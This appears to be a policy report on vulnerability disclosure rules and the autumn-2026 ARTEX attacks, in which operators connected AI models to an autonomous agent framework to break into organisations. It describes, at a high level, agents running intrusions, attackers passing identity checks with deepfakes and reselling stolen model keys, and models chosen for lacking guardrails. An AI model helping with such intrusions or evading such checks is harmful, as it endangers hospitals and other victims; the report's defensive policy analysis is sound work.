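The voluntary system relies on finders threatening to publish a flaw if the software's maker doesn't fix it in time, though nothing stops them from selling it to a spy agency instead. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives makers 90 days before it publishes. The CERT Coordination Center, an American body that passes on reports, gives them 45. The PHP developers released their fix 71 days after Calif's report, which would have met Project Zero's deadline but missed CERT's by 26 days.

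The European law does not require developers to report unexploited flaws, so PHP's developers would not have had to tell the authorities anything in August, when only friendly researchers had an attack. If the Foundation had learned of Amazon's evidence on 17 October and considered it reliable, it would have had to send the authorities a warning by the next day and the details by 20 October, as the secret was leaking. The Foundation would probably count as an open-source "steward", which has lighter duties than a commercial maker and cannot be fined. Commercial makers can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

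In October 2023, dozens of security experts objected in an open letter that the 24-hour duty would give governments a running list of unfixed flaws, which spies could use or steal. Lawmakers kept the deadline but let the national team that receives a report delay sharing it with other countries in exceptional cases. Because the duty covers only flaws already under attack, at least one attacker knows each flaw before any government does, which makes the list much less valuable to a spy than China's list.

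China's rule applies even to flaws that have not yet been used in an attack. It also bans sharing details of an unpublished flaw with foreign organisations other than the maker, and generally bans publishing them before there is a fix. In 2021 the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud company, which had told the American maintainers of a widely used program about a critical flaw without promptly telling the ministry. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in the Atlantic Council report *Sleight of Hand*, traced how reports of flaws also reach bodies tied to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. Microsoft wrote in its *Digital Defense Report* (2022) that the rule probably helped explain a rise in Chinese state hackers' use of zero-days, though it could not show that any particular attack began with a flaw reported under the rule.

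The rule creates a problem for embargoes everywhere. A Chinese company that builds PHP into its products needs early warning as much as Red Hat does, but it would have to tell the ministry within two days. Leaving the company off the early-warning list would expose its customers, including hospitals outside China. No public evidence suggests that the October attackers learned of the PHP flaws through a report to the ministry.

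Executive Order 14409 takes the lightest approach. According to the Federal Register, the clearinghouse is to coordinate searches for flaws, confirm what companies find, and set priorities for writing and distributing fixes. If it did this well, it could address two failures seen in the ledger: several teams reporting the same flaw and maintainers receiving unchecked reports. But companies take part voluntarily. The order also gives the National Security Agency a role in forming the clearinghouse and leaves open whether the agency may use a flaw before its maker has fixed it. An explicit ban on such use would give companies more reason to share what they find.

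### Deadlines, publication and attacks

The threat of publication seems to speed up fixes. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that once a flaw was public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Google reported in 2022 that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix flaws reported by its Project Zero team in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Google had no comparison group, and most of the vendors were large companies with staff available to fix flaws. Neither result is strong evidence of how volunteers with full-time jobs elsewhere would respond.

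Publishing a flaw also helps attackers. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) found that releasing a fix for a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks, which then declined. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) found that attacks on flaws that attackers had already used in secret increased up to 100,000-fold after publication.

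Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared immediate publication of flaws with limited disclosure. Immediate publication made attacks start sooner and reach more targets, although the total volume of attacks stayed about the same. The effect was larger in periods when many flaws became public, perhaps because defenders were overloaded. If that still holds, publishing a flaw before its fix is ready is riskier in 2026, when many flaws are becoming public.

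All these studies predate AI agents that can cheaply turn a fix into an attack, as GLM-5.3 did for Firefox, so the spike in attacks after each fix is probably sharper now than they found. Keeping technical details secret for a few weeks after a fix used to give some protection to users who were slow to install it, but it gives much less when a cheap model can work out the details from the fix itself.

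AI also makes long embargoes riskier, because it may help someone else find the flaw before the embargo ends. Two 2017 studies estimated the yearly chance of such a rediscovery. The RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* put it at 5.7% for a private collection of exploits, while *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, put it at 15 to 20% based on records of flaws in browsers and phones. At 20% a year, a flaw kept secret for 71 days has about a 4% chance of being found by someone else. If AI raised the yearly rate to 80%, a hypothetical figure, the chance would be about 27%.

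Three teams reported the PHP problem within two weeks, which suggests that the old rediscovery rates are now too low for software that many people scan with AI. This is a reason to shorten deadlines where the maker has the staff to meet them. For PHP, a short deadline might have done harm, because publication on day 45 would have come before the fix. A rule could set a short default deadline and allow an extension if the maker shows it is working on the fix full time.

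### Maintainers without money

Much of the software in the hospital's portal probably comes from open-source projects that nobody is obliged to maintain. A disclosure deadline cannot make a volunteer work faster. If the volunteer misses it, publication leaves users with a publicly known flaw and no fix.

AI has increased the number of reports these projects have to read. Since July the PHP security team has published 15 flaws and read over 100 reports that were wrong, repeated an earlier report or described a problem nobody could reproduce. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had made public, 19 were not vulnerabilities, 6 were of low severity and 9 still awaited assessment. At a hypothetical four hours per report, checking the 25 assessed reports would have taken 100 hours and confirmed six minor flaws. Companies' security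 teams have told VulnCheck that they are overwhelmed too.

Since 26 October, curl's maintainers have accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public. This saves them the work of keeping minor flaws secret, but it also lets attackers read the reports. If the finder has rated a dangerous flaw too low, attackers learn of it at the same time as the maintainers.

Checking reports before sending them reduces the burden on maintainers. KIberblick runs a small AI search and confirms every finding before reporting it. It reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. Maintainers had far less to read for those 96 fixes from 120 reports than for 629 fixes from 5,087 reports. KIberblick has an interest in this comparison, which flatters it, and checking limits how many flaws it can report. A disclosure rule could still require companies that run large-scale AI searches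 to confirm each finding, remove duplicates and offer a draft fix, unless the maintainer asks for raw results.

Fixing flaws also takes money. The PHP Foundation (2026) announced in May that a grant from Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, would help pay for a new security team. With that team, it could assign several people to the August reports full time. The fix had stalled two years earlier, when the Foundation had fewer resources. Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, reports that the Foundation now wants the companies that run on PHP to pay for its security.

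From December 2027, under European law, a company that finds a flaw in an open-source component of its product must tell the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written. The law does not require companies to pay maintainers, but it should spare some maintainers from writing fixes alone.

### Equipment that cannot be updated

A fix does not protect systems that cannot install it. Greig cites a scan by VirusTotal, a Google-owned security service, that identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, about 15%, showed old versions that the PHP project no longer fixes. Some of these systems may not have been vulnerable. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive the fix.

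A hospital might have a ten-year-old scanner whose control page runs on PHP and whose maker has gone out of business. Keeping a PHP flaw secret to protect the scanner would leave millions of other systems unfixed, and once a fix is released, attackers can learn of the flaw from it. The PHP team took a better approach by helping distributors adapt the fix for some unsupported versions and giving firewall companies time to prepare. A disclosure rule could require such interim protection with every critical release, along with plain advice on which equipment to disconnect. Whether the law should then force the hospital to act is a separate question about security duties.

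### Flaws that governments keep

Spy agencies also look for flaws and sometimes keep them secret for use in their own operations. In the United States, an interagency board weighs whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw or keep it secret, under rules the White House published in 2017. GCHQ runs a similar process in Britain. Agencies argue that some secret flaws let them watch terrorists and hostile states, and that telling the maker would end that access.

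One decision to withhold a flaw ended up harming hospitals. The National Security Agency had kept a flaw in Windows secret and built an attack on it, which leaked in April 2017. A month later, attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted at least 81 health trusts in England. The US and UK blamed North Korea. Microsoft had released a fix in March, so installing it sooner would also have prevented much of the damage.

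The case for keeping a flaw secret depends on nobody else finding it. At RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, the chance that someone else finds it within three years is about 16%. At 20% a year it is about 49%, and AI has probably raised the rate for widely used software. A government that set its policy by the older figures should review the flaws it still holds, starting with those in software that hospitals and power companies use. Scanning that software with the best current model would be a cheap way to test whether others could find the flaws. If the model finds one, the government should assume that others soon will.

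### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

In early December *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. The agency had also asked them to limit further work to a small team in contact with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found with AI.

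The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, announced no pause and said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

Coordinated disclosure works poorly for weaknesses in cryptographic methods. PHP's developers can write a fix for a flaw in weeks, but a weakness in a cryptographic method may affect products from thousands of makers. Replacing the method can take years because every device that uses it must change along with the devices it communicates with. No embargo could include everyone who needs to prepare. Updates would also not protect encrypted messages that an attacker had already stored and could read later.

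The existing rules offer little help. The European reporting duty applies to flaws that attackers are exploiting in particular products, and the US clearinghouse deals with software vulnerabilities. The National Security Agency has the expertise to judge the findings, but it has a reason to keep some weaknesses secret because it breaks into foreign communications as well as protecting American ones.

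The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The PHP case supports her point, since separate teams found the same problem within days. Withholding the details is easier to defend if the companies use the time to help people replace the weak methods.

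A rule for such cases could require the finder to brief an independent panel of cryptographers and the bodies that set technical standards, in more than one country, and to review every few months whether the finding should stay secret. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that its ledger shows each unpublished flaw as a hash, a short code computed from the flaw's details that reveals nothing about them. The companies could also publish hashes of their withheld findings now, using a method that the findings do not affect. Outsiders could then check later what the companies had known in December 2026 and how long they had kept it secret.

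## The ARTEX attacks of autumn 2026

Disclosure rules work when the finder of a flaw can tell the software's maker and wait for a fix. Many of the break-ins of autumn 2026 involved mistakes that only the victim could correct, such as a weak password or a leaked login. Attackers found these mistakes with ARTEX, a free attack framework. A developer calling himself Autumn-27 had published it on GitHub in July, saying it was for authorised security testing. Attackers were misusing it by August, according to the FBI's alert of 13 November 2026, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework*.

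The FBI listed victims in ten sectors, including health care, energy, government and finance. In South Korea, criminals used ARTEX to steal personal information about roughly 67,000 people from financial institutions. Attackers also hit Japanese financial institutions, according to Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026). The European Commission's powers over AI developers did not prevent an October breach of its own network, in which attackers reportedly used ARTEX, Martin wrote.

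Microsoft found that Chinese state-backed hackers had used ARTEX in an attack through ConnectWise, a company that makes IT management software. The FBI first wrote in an alert that this attack gave the hackers access to the systems of more than 2,250 ConnectWise customers. A later version of the alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), mentions only attempted sign-ins to those systems, so the hackers may have entered far fewer customers' systems.

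The alert came out during a run of technology outages in the United States, and some people connected the two. No evidence linked the outages to ARTEX, as Stanton reported in *What is ARTEX?* (2026).

### What the agents did and what people decided

An operator installs ARTEX on a server, connects it to an AI model and describes a goal in ordinary language. ARTEX then divides the work among agents, which can handle every stage from surveying the target to copying its data. The FBI found that in some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access, meaning control of powerful accounts, less than three hours after first targeting the victim.

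People still pick the targets and supervise the agents, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). In the 2025 espionage campaign, people also had to build the framework, which was the hardest part. ARTEX gave everyone else a free framework. The work left to people takes little skill, and the FBI wrote that attackers with minimal expertise could now run complex operations against several targets at once. ThreatRoundup reported that the security firm CrowdStrike linked a single group to an October campaign against more than 200 organisations.

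Some of the attacks in Britain caused downtime. Others left a way back into the network that a person or another agent could use later, according to Faisal's *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (2026). An organisation that stops the agents therefore still has to look for whatever they left behind.

On 5 December the FBI widened its warning to other automated tools. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) calls ARTEX one example of a broader shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks". (An executive order requires US agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence".) The FBI did not name any victims or say how many incidents there had been. CISA said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*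 (2026).

Japan has published better numbers. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). At that pace, October's total would have been about 1,600, more than eight times the spring level. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total covers all unauthorised access, and one break-in at a shared supplier can lead dozens of its customers to file reports.

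Even so, the Japanese figures have a baseline, which the American and British warnings lack. The figures exist because Japanese law requires businesses to report such breaches. The reports may not have stopped any attacks, but they gave the government an early and fairly clear sign that something had changed.

### The removal from GitHub

On 8 October the developer took the code down. *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) reports that he wrote that he had no connection to the attacks, that malicious use ran "entirely counter to my original intent", and that ARTEX would become closed-source. An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day. By 24 November users had copied it there more than 6,900 times, and nearly 18,500 had bookmarked it. The original had at most about 2,000 bookmarks after its first ten weeks.

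Operators control ARTEX through a web page called a console, which many leave visible to the whole internet. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that 8,427 consoles were visible at some point between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal. The security firm Intezer counted them by searching internet-scan records from the company Validin.

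The count is a poor guide to the number of attackers. Many consoles belong to researchers and professional security testers, and nobody has published their share. Intezer also counted internet addresses, so it counted a console again each time its operator moved it to a new one. The median console stayed reachable for eight days, and an operator who moved that often would have added about six to the total between the removal and 24 November. But the count excludes consoles behind a firewall, where a careful attacker would put one.

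About 4,200 consoles were online in the last week of the count, a better estimate of how many were in use at one time. In early November, the security firm Censys had found 1,465 servers with exposed consoles, according to Lake's *ARTEX* (2026). Some of the difference may come from the firms' different methods rather than from growth.

The developer's removal of the code failed to stop ARTEX from spreading. The Hacker News wrote that the removal was supposed to slow ARTEX down and that "the opposite happened", but the numbers don't show that the removal sped it up. New consoles went from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal. However, 831 had already appeared by 8 October, and most of those must have come in the previous five or six weeks, at an average of about 140 a week. ARTEX was therefore already spreading fast, and news of the attacks would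 have drawn more users whether or not the developer removed the code.

A government could have gone further by ordering GitHub, an American company, to delete the copies too. This would have made the code harder for beginners to find. *I'm not going to remove the repository* (Cox, 2026) found several people still distributing ARTEX on GitHub in late November. But copies also exist on other sites, and the FBI reported that attackers could get a commercial version. The security firm ReversingLabs has analysed 184 builds from 11 variants of the code.

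An order in August, when few people had the code, might have gained more time. But ARTEX then looked like many other free testing tools, most of which never cause a wave of attacks. Removing every such tool as a precaution would deprive defenders of a lot of useful software.

### Familiar weaknesses, noisy attacks

The NCSC published its post on the attacks, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on 24 November. The agency had predicted in May 2025 that by 2027 AI would increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. The attacks broadly fitted that forecast, since none of the weaknesses was new. According to Martin, the NCSC found that frameworks such as ARTEX work faster than people, search more thoroughly and learn immediately from failed attempts. A forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes.

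The agents are also noisy, so defenders can detect them easily. The NCSC warned that this might change if later frameworks were built for stealth. It concluded that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The FBI's account offers some support for that conclusion, since it describes ordinary security software on victims' machines blocking some of the agents' attempts to spread.

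The NCSC's finding is biased, though, because the agency can only describe attacks that somebody noticed, and a quiet intrusion through an unknown flaw might not be in its sample. "Preventable" also describes what victims could have done. Security agencies have recommended much the same practices for years, and the victims had not adopted all of them.

Detection helps only if someone responds in time. Suppose agents set off an alarm at the hypothetical hospital at one in the morning. If they work as fast as the quickest agents the FBI described, they control a powerful account by four, but the IT staff don't arrive until eight. The FBI's December advice is to let software cut off stolen accounts and isolate machines automatically, and to have staff review the decisions afterwards. This conflicts somewhat with the concern of the NCSC's David Chismon that a mistaken automatic action could disrupt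 a live system. For the hospital, the sensible compromise is probably to automate easily reversed steps, such as suspending an administrator's account overnight, and to have a person decide whether to act on systems that treat patients.

Faster disclosure of software flaws would have changed little. The FBI wrote that these attacks chain together several small configuration mistakes. Such mistakes are specific to one organisation and rarely appear on lists of flaws. Faster incident reporting could have helped more. The FBI's first alert on ARTEX came about three months after the misuse began and five weeks after the developer publicly acknowledged it. In a campaign against more than 200 organisations, a report from one of the first victims could have warned the rest, provided an agency passed it on within hours.

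### Who could have cut off the models

ARTEX has no AI model of its own. Operators can connect it to almost any model, including Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Analysts most often found Chinese models on servers that attackers controlled. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common because, the FBI wrote, they were capable and fairly cheap and had no observable guardrails against this kind of work. The NCSC also pointed to cheap open-weight models and illegal resellers.

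The chance of cutting off an attacker depends on how he gets the model:

| Source of the model | Who could notice the attack | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| His own account with a provider | The provider | Refusals, bans, identity checks |
| A key stolen from a customer | The provider, or the customer who gets the bill | Spending limits, keys that expire quickly |
| Resold access | The provider, which sees only the reseller's account | Closing accounts, lawsuits, prosecution |
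| An open-weight model on a hosting company's servers | The hosting company | Monitoring by the host |
| An open-weight model on his own computers | Nobody outside | Nothing at the model level |

Testing before release would have affected few of these attackers. Pre-release tests concentrate on the most capable models, and attackers did not need those to find a weak password. The American testing framework also excludes open models. A European regulator could have tested a DeepSeek model connected to ARTEX, as Riegler and colleagues recommend for public attack frameworks generally. In August, such a test might have given defenders a useful warning that a cheap model was now good enough for ordinary intrusions.

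Identity checks apply only to the first row of the table, and attackers can get past them. Greig reports that Amazon studied several groups using ARTEX and found one campaign that used live deepfakes to pass identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. AI providers that ask for a selfie are vulnerable to the same technique.

Amazon also described a large operation that stole credentials for AI models and used those models to search for more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stolen key works for 20 days and agents using it find another every 10 days. Each key then leads to two more, and the operation grows. If the provider cancels each key within seven days, it leads to at most 0.7 new keys on average, and the operation eventually runs out. Expiry after a week, which Anthropic requires in its scheme for vetted defenders, could therefore end such an operation without anyone identifying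 the thieves. Low default spending limits would work in a similar way. Both measures inconvenience honest customers, whose software stops if they forget to renew a key or raise a limit.

### Resellers and hosting companies

A reseller is a better target than any one of its customers, because shutting it down can cut them all off at once. Microsoft tried this in December 2024, before ARTEX existed, by suing a group that had used exposed customer credentials to enter its AI service and resell altered access to it. A US court let Microsoft seize a website central to the business, and in February 2025 the company named four suspects, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The buyers in that case were making abusive images, but the same legal method would work against a reseller who supplies intruders.

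A lawsuit against a reseller takes weeks at best, and the reseller can reopen under another name in a day. Providers can act faster by looking for single accounts that carry the work of many unrelated people, as resellers' accounts do. They would act faster still if they told one another about resellers whose accounts they had closed, and a law could protect them from liability for doing so. Some legitimate businesses that build products on a model have accounts that look the same, so a provider would need to ask the account holder before closing one.

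The row for hosting companies may be the most neglected. Nobody can control the files of an open-weight model, but running a large model takes expensive hardware, so an attacker may find it easier to rent access from DeepSeek or from a company that hosts its models. Nobody has published how many ARTEX operators did this, but any who did sent their requests through a company that could have seen them.

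The formula from the first section can illustrate the difference with invented numbers. Suppose 30% of ARTEX attempts use American hosted models, providers block half of these, and 90% of the blocked attackers switch to another model. Access limits then prevent 1.5% of attempts. Now suppose the hosts of open-weight models also monitor, so that 80% of attempts use a monitored service. If providers again block half, and only half of the blocked attackers find a substitute, the limits prevent 20%. The second case depends on cooperation from hosts in China and elsewhere. If only American and European hosts had to monitor, many attackers would switch to hosts in other countries or run models on their own machines.

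### Arrests and seized servers

The FBI announced no arrests or charges and named no culprits when it issued its December notice, Skinner reported. Some of the suspects work for a state that will not extradite them. The criminals who robbed South Korean institutions are easier to arrest, since they have to move money and may travel, but such cases usually take years. Prosecution may deter later attackers, but it could hardly have stopped these attacks, which grew from a handful of new consoles a week to about a thousand in three months.

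Police can seize or disconnect servers more quickly. The best precedent involves a commercial security-testing tool that criminals had copied for years without a licence from its American maker, Fortra. Europol announced in July 2024 that police and companies had reported 690 internet addresses running such copies to service providers in 27 countries, and that 593 were offline within a week. Fortra reported in March 2025 that unauthorised copies had fallen by 80% over two years. Fortra benefits from that result, and it did not measure how many criminals had moved to other software. Still, this is a measured effect on the use of an attack tool, and few interventions against AI-assisted intrusion have one.

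ARTEX would be harder to suppress in this way. Fortra can tell a paying customer from a thief, but everyone who downloads ARTEX gets the same free code. An exposed console does not prove that its operator has attacked anyone, and if police disconnected all 4,200, they would cut off many legitimate testers. Takedowns could also come too late, because Fortra said it took up to two weeks on average to get a server removed, and half of the ARTEX consoles disappeared within eight days. The best targets are consoles that victims' records link to an attack and that stayed up for 30 days or more, as 1,458 did.

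Prosecuting the developer would be difficult. The Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on computer crime, requires its members to outlaw tools made primarily for hacking, but only where the maker or seller intends a crime, and it excludes authorised testing. China has not joined it, and press reports identify the developer as a Chinese security engineer. People who kept distributing the code after October are in a weaker legal position. In Britain it is a crime to supply a tool while believing that someone is likely to use it to break into computers, and by November the FBI had said publicly that attackers were doing so. A prosecutor would still have to prove what the distributor believed, and explain why the thousands of legitimate users did not make innocent use just as likely.

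### The dispute over open-weight models

On 20 November, a week after the FBI's alert, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models. They found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting the models because they were cheap, effective and easy to adapt, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairmen called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models instead.

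These recommendations might reduce some risks, such as a hidden weakness in a model that a power company relies on, but they would not have hindered the ARTEX attacks. A procurement ban affects companies that comply to keep their federal contracts, not criminals who connect ARTEX to a DeepSeek model. Replacing Chinese open models with American ones would not help either, because attackers can download those as well.

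The ban could hurt some victims. After commercial models refused to help, Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to analyse its July breach. Under the chairmen's proposal, a hospital that counted as sensitive infrastructure could not do the same unless a good American open model was available. An exemption for incident response would fix this with little downside.

Stricter proposals would restrict the release of models, because nobody can recall a model once it is released. The attacks also suggest that a model can do damage without being the best in the world. DeepSeek's models are so cheap to run that a criminal can pay for hundreds of failed attempts.

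Opponents argue that a restriction should depend on the harm a model adds to what attackers can already do. The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency took this position in July 2024, when it found too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models and recommended that the government monitor the risk. The NCSC's findings partly support this view, because the weaknesses were old and the agents' tools gave attackers nothing new. If organisations fixed the weaknesses, the models would matter much less.

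Much of the disagreement is about whether a large increase in ordinary attacks counts as added harm. A skilled person might have been able to carry out any of the ARTEX intrusions in 2020. But there were too few skilled people to attack every badly defended organisation, and that shortage protected many of those organisations. Japan's figures suggest that this protection is disappearing. On this view, cheap open-weight models have added substantial harm without introducing any new technique.

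A restriction would still need to cover the developers whose models attackers use. Attackers preferred Chinese models, so an American or European law on releases would mostly bind other companies. The Chinese government could regulate DeepSeek directly. Other governments can negotiate with Beijing, or ask Chinese developers to delay a release while they test the model and warn defenders, as Z.ai briefly did with GLM-5.3. A delay of a few weeks wouldn't prevent misuse, but it would be only a small burden on the developer.

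### Security tools with two uses

ARTEX also raises an older dispute over whether attack tools should be published. Defenders have long used these tools on their own systems, because trying an attack is the surest way to learn whether it works. The FBI's December notice recommends automated testing to find routes to powerful accounts before automated attackers do. A large bank can hire a firm to do this. For the hospital, a free framework and a few dollars of computing may be the only affordable option, so a ban on publishing such tools would weaken some of the organisations that most need help.

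Since 2021, GitHub's rules have explicitly allowed security tools that have both good and bad uses, but the company can step in when attackers use its site to deliver an attack. Running ARTEX on a separate server does not clearly fall under that exception, which may be one reason the copies stayed up.

Governments have tried to control trade in such tools. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, agreed to cover systems for operating intrusion software. Security researchers objected that the draft American rule would stop them from sharing information about software flaws across borders, and the Commerce Department did not issue its rule until 2021, with exceptions for much defensive work. American export law can slow the sale of a spying product to a foreign police force, but it generally exempts software published for anyone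 to download, such as a free framework on GitHub.

A narrower rule could require developers to build tools that verify the operator controls a system before their agents touch it, much as a website owner proves control of an address to get a security certificate. The developer of ARTEX said he meant it for authorised tests within a defined scope, yet an operator could direct it at anyone. A skilled attacker would delete the check from open code and might publish the altered version, just as the translators of ARTEX published their altered version within a day. The check would mainly stop careless users and some beginners. It would also give prosecutors better evidence of intent, because removing it would be a deliberate act.

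A developer could instead keep the most dangerous parts closed and offer them to vetted testers, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their least restricted models. The developer of ARTEX announced a closed version only after thousands of people could get the open one. If he had started with a hosted service, he could have seen which organisations his users were attacking in August and blocked those users. However, free tools would reach fewer small defenders under this approach, and any law requiring it would have to define "attack framework" narrowly enough to exclude the scanning software that hospitals use every day.

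## Security duties for critical infrastructure

A security duty legally requires organisations to fix weaknesses like those exploited in the ARTEX attacks. It helps whichever AI model attackers use, including an open-weight model run on their own computers, but only at organisations that the law covers and that comply. The US government has imposed such a duty on its own agencies since at least 2019.

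### The US patching deadlines

In November 2021 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 22-01, which ordered federal civilian agencies to fix every flaw in its public Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue by a deadline. CISA adds a flaw once it has a standard reference number, a clear remedy (usually an update from the maker) and reliable evidence that attackers have used it or tried to. A researcher's demonstration of an attack is not enough. Agencies had two weeks by default to fix a flaw numbered in 2021 or later and six months for an older one, though CISA often allowed three weeks for newer flaws and could demand a fix within days. An agency that could not fix a flaw in time had to disconnect the affected system.

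On 10 June 2026 CISA combined this directive with one from 2019 on internet-facing systems. The combined directive, *BOD 26-04* (2026), ranks each fix by whether outsiders can reach the system, whether the flaw is on the list, whether an attacker can automate every step of using it, and whether the attacker would gain partial or total control. An agency must therefore quickly fix a listed flaw that gives total control of a public benefits portal, but it can defer an unlisted flaw in an internal room-booking program. The security firm Tenable notes that under the old rule every listed flaw had the same deadline, whatever system it was in.

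CISA cited AI as one reason for the change, because attackers who use it may turn a published fix into an attack faster. CISA (2026) also requires agencies, in some cases, to check whether an intruder got in before the fix was installed. This check matters because installing the fix does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

The directive exempts national security systems. It does not bind contractors directly, but agencies must review their contracts with them. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, gave cloud companies until 7 December 2026 to adopt matching rules. A private hospital has no duty under the directive. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, CISA's acting director, Nick Anderson, could only encourage other organisations to adopt similar practices.

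### Deadlines without penalties

Directive 22-01 required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general concluded that CISA has no power to compel agencies to carry out its directives (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*).

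The inspector general was examining a different directive, on the security of cloud services. Bureaucracy Times' *The Directive Was Binding. The Compliance Was Optional* (2026) reports that 86% of 102 agencies missed the June 2025 deadline and 76% still had not complied eight months later. Changing the settings of a whole cloud system takes more work than installing one update, so these figures probably overstate how often agencies ignore patching deadlines.

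Some agencies also don't know what equipment they own, so they can't fix flaws in the devices they've missed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, looked at 22 agencies that had to list their networked devices by September 2024. Two years after that deadline, only seven had met all the requirements, according to GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026).

Even so, agencies seem to fix listed flaws faster than other organisations do. Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for weaknesses, found in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024) that federal civilian agencies were 56% more likely than other organisations to meet CISA's deadlines. Organisations overall fixed about 40% of listed flaws on time, so the agencies' rate was perhaps 62%.

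The legal duty may not explain the whole difference, because CISA also gives agencies free scanning and monitoring tools. The list also seems to affect organisations that have no duty to follow it. Bitsight found that the median listed flaw stayed open for 174 days, against 621 days for flaws not on the list. Some of that gap would exist without the list, since flaws under attack get more publicity.

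According to CISA's own 2023 figures, agencies fixed listed flaws nine days faster on average than unlisted ones, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. Comparing flaws within the same agencies removes differences between agencies and private companies, but the listed flaws were also more urgent.

None of these figures measures intrusions, and an agency can meet its deadline and still be breached. In July 2024 attackers entered a federal agency through a flaw in GeoServer, a program for publishing maps, 11 days after the flaw became public and four days before CISA listed it. They used the same flaw to enter a second server on 24 July, before the agency's 5 August deadline to fix it. The agency's staff had also missed an alert from its security software on 15 July, according to CISA's 2025 account of the case.

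### NIS2, the UK bill and CIRCIA

Three broader laws cover private operators of essential services.

| | EU: NIS2 | UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | US: CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors | Energy, transport, health, water and digital services, plus data centres, IT service firms and designated suppliers | About 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, by CISA's 2024 estimate |
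| Security measures | Ten kinds, including backups, supplier checks and stronger logins | Measures proportionate to the risk, with details in later regulations | None |
| Time to report | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72, final report in a month | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 | 72 hours for a serious incident, 24 for a ransom payment |
| Highest penalty | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | No set fine; a subpoena, then court |
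| Stage reached in 2026 | In force through national laws | Went to the House of Lords in June | Final rule under White House review in November |

NIS2 is a directive, so each EU country has to write it into national law. The deadline was October 2024, but in May 2025 the European Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27 countries that had not finished. Germany's law took effect only in December 2025. For organisations classed as "important" rather than "essential", countries must set a maximum fine of at least €7 million or 1.4% of turnover. Managers can also be personally liable, which may get a board's attention sooner than the prospect of a fine.

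The British bill would update 2018 regulations based on the EU's earlier directive. Comms Council UK's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill undergoes second reading* (2026) said the bill would bring the UK closer to NIS2 and predicted that it would become law in mid-2026. The House of Commons debated its remaining stages on 16 June, and UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists a House of Lords version dated the next day. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* says ministers plan to phase in the main duties through secondary legislation after the bill becomes law. Operators have to follow the 2018 regulations until those duties take effect.

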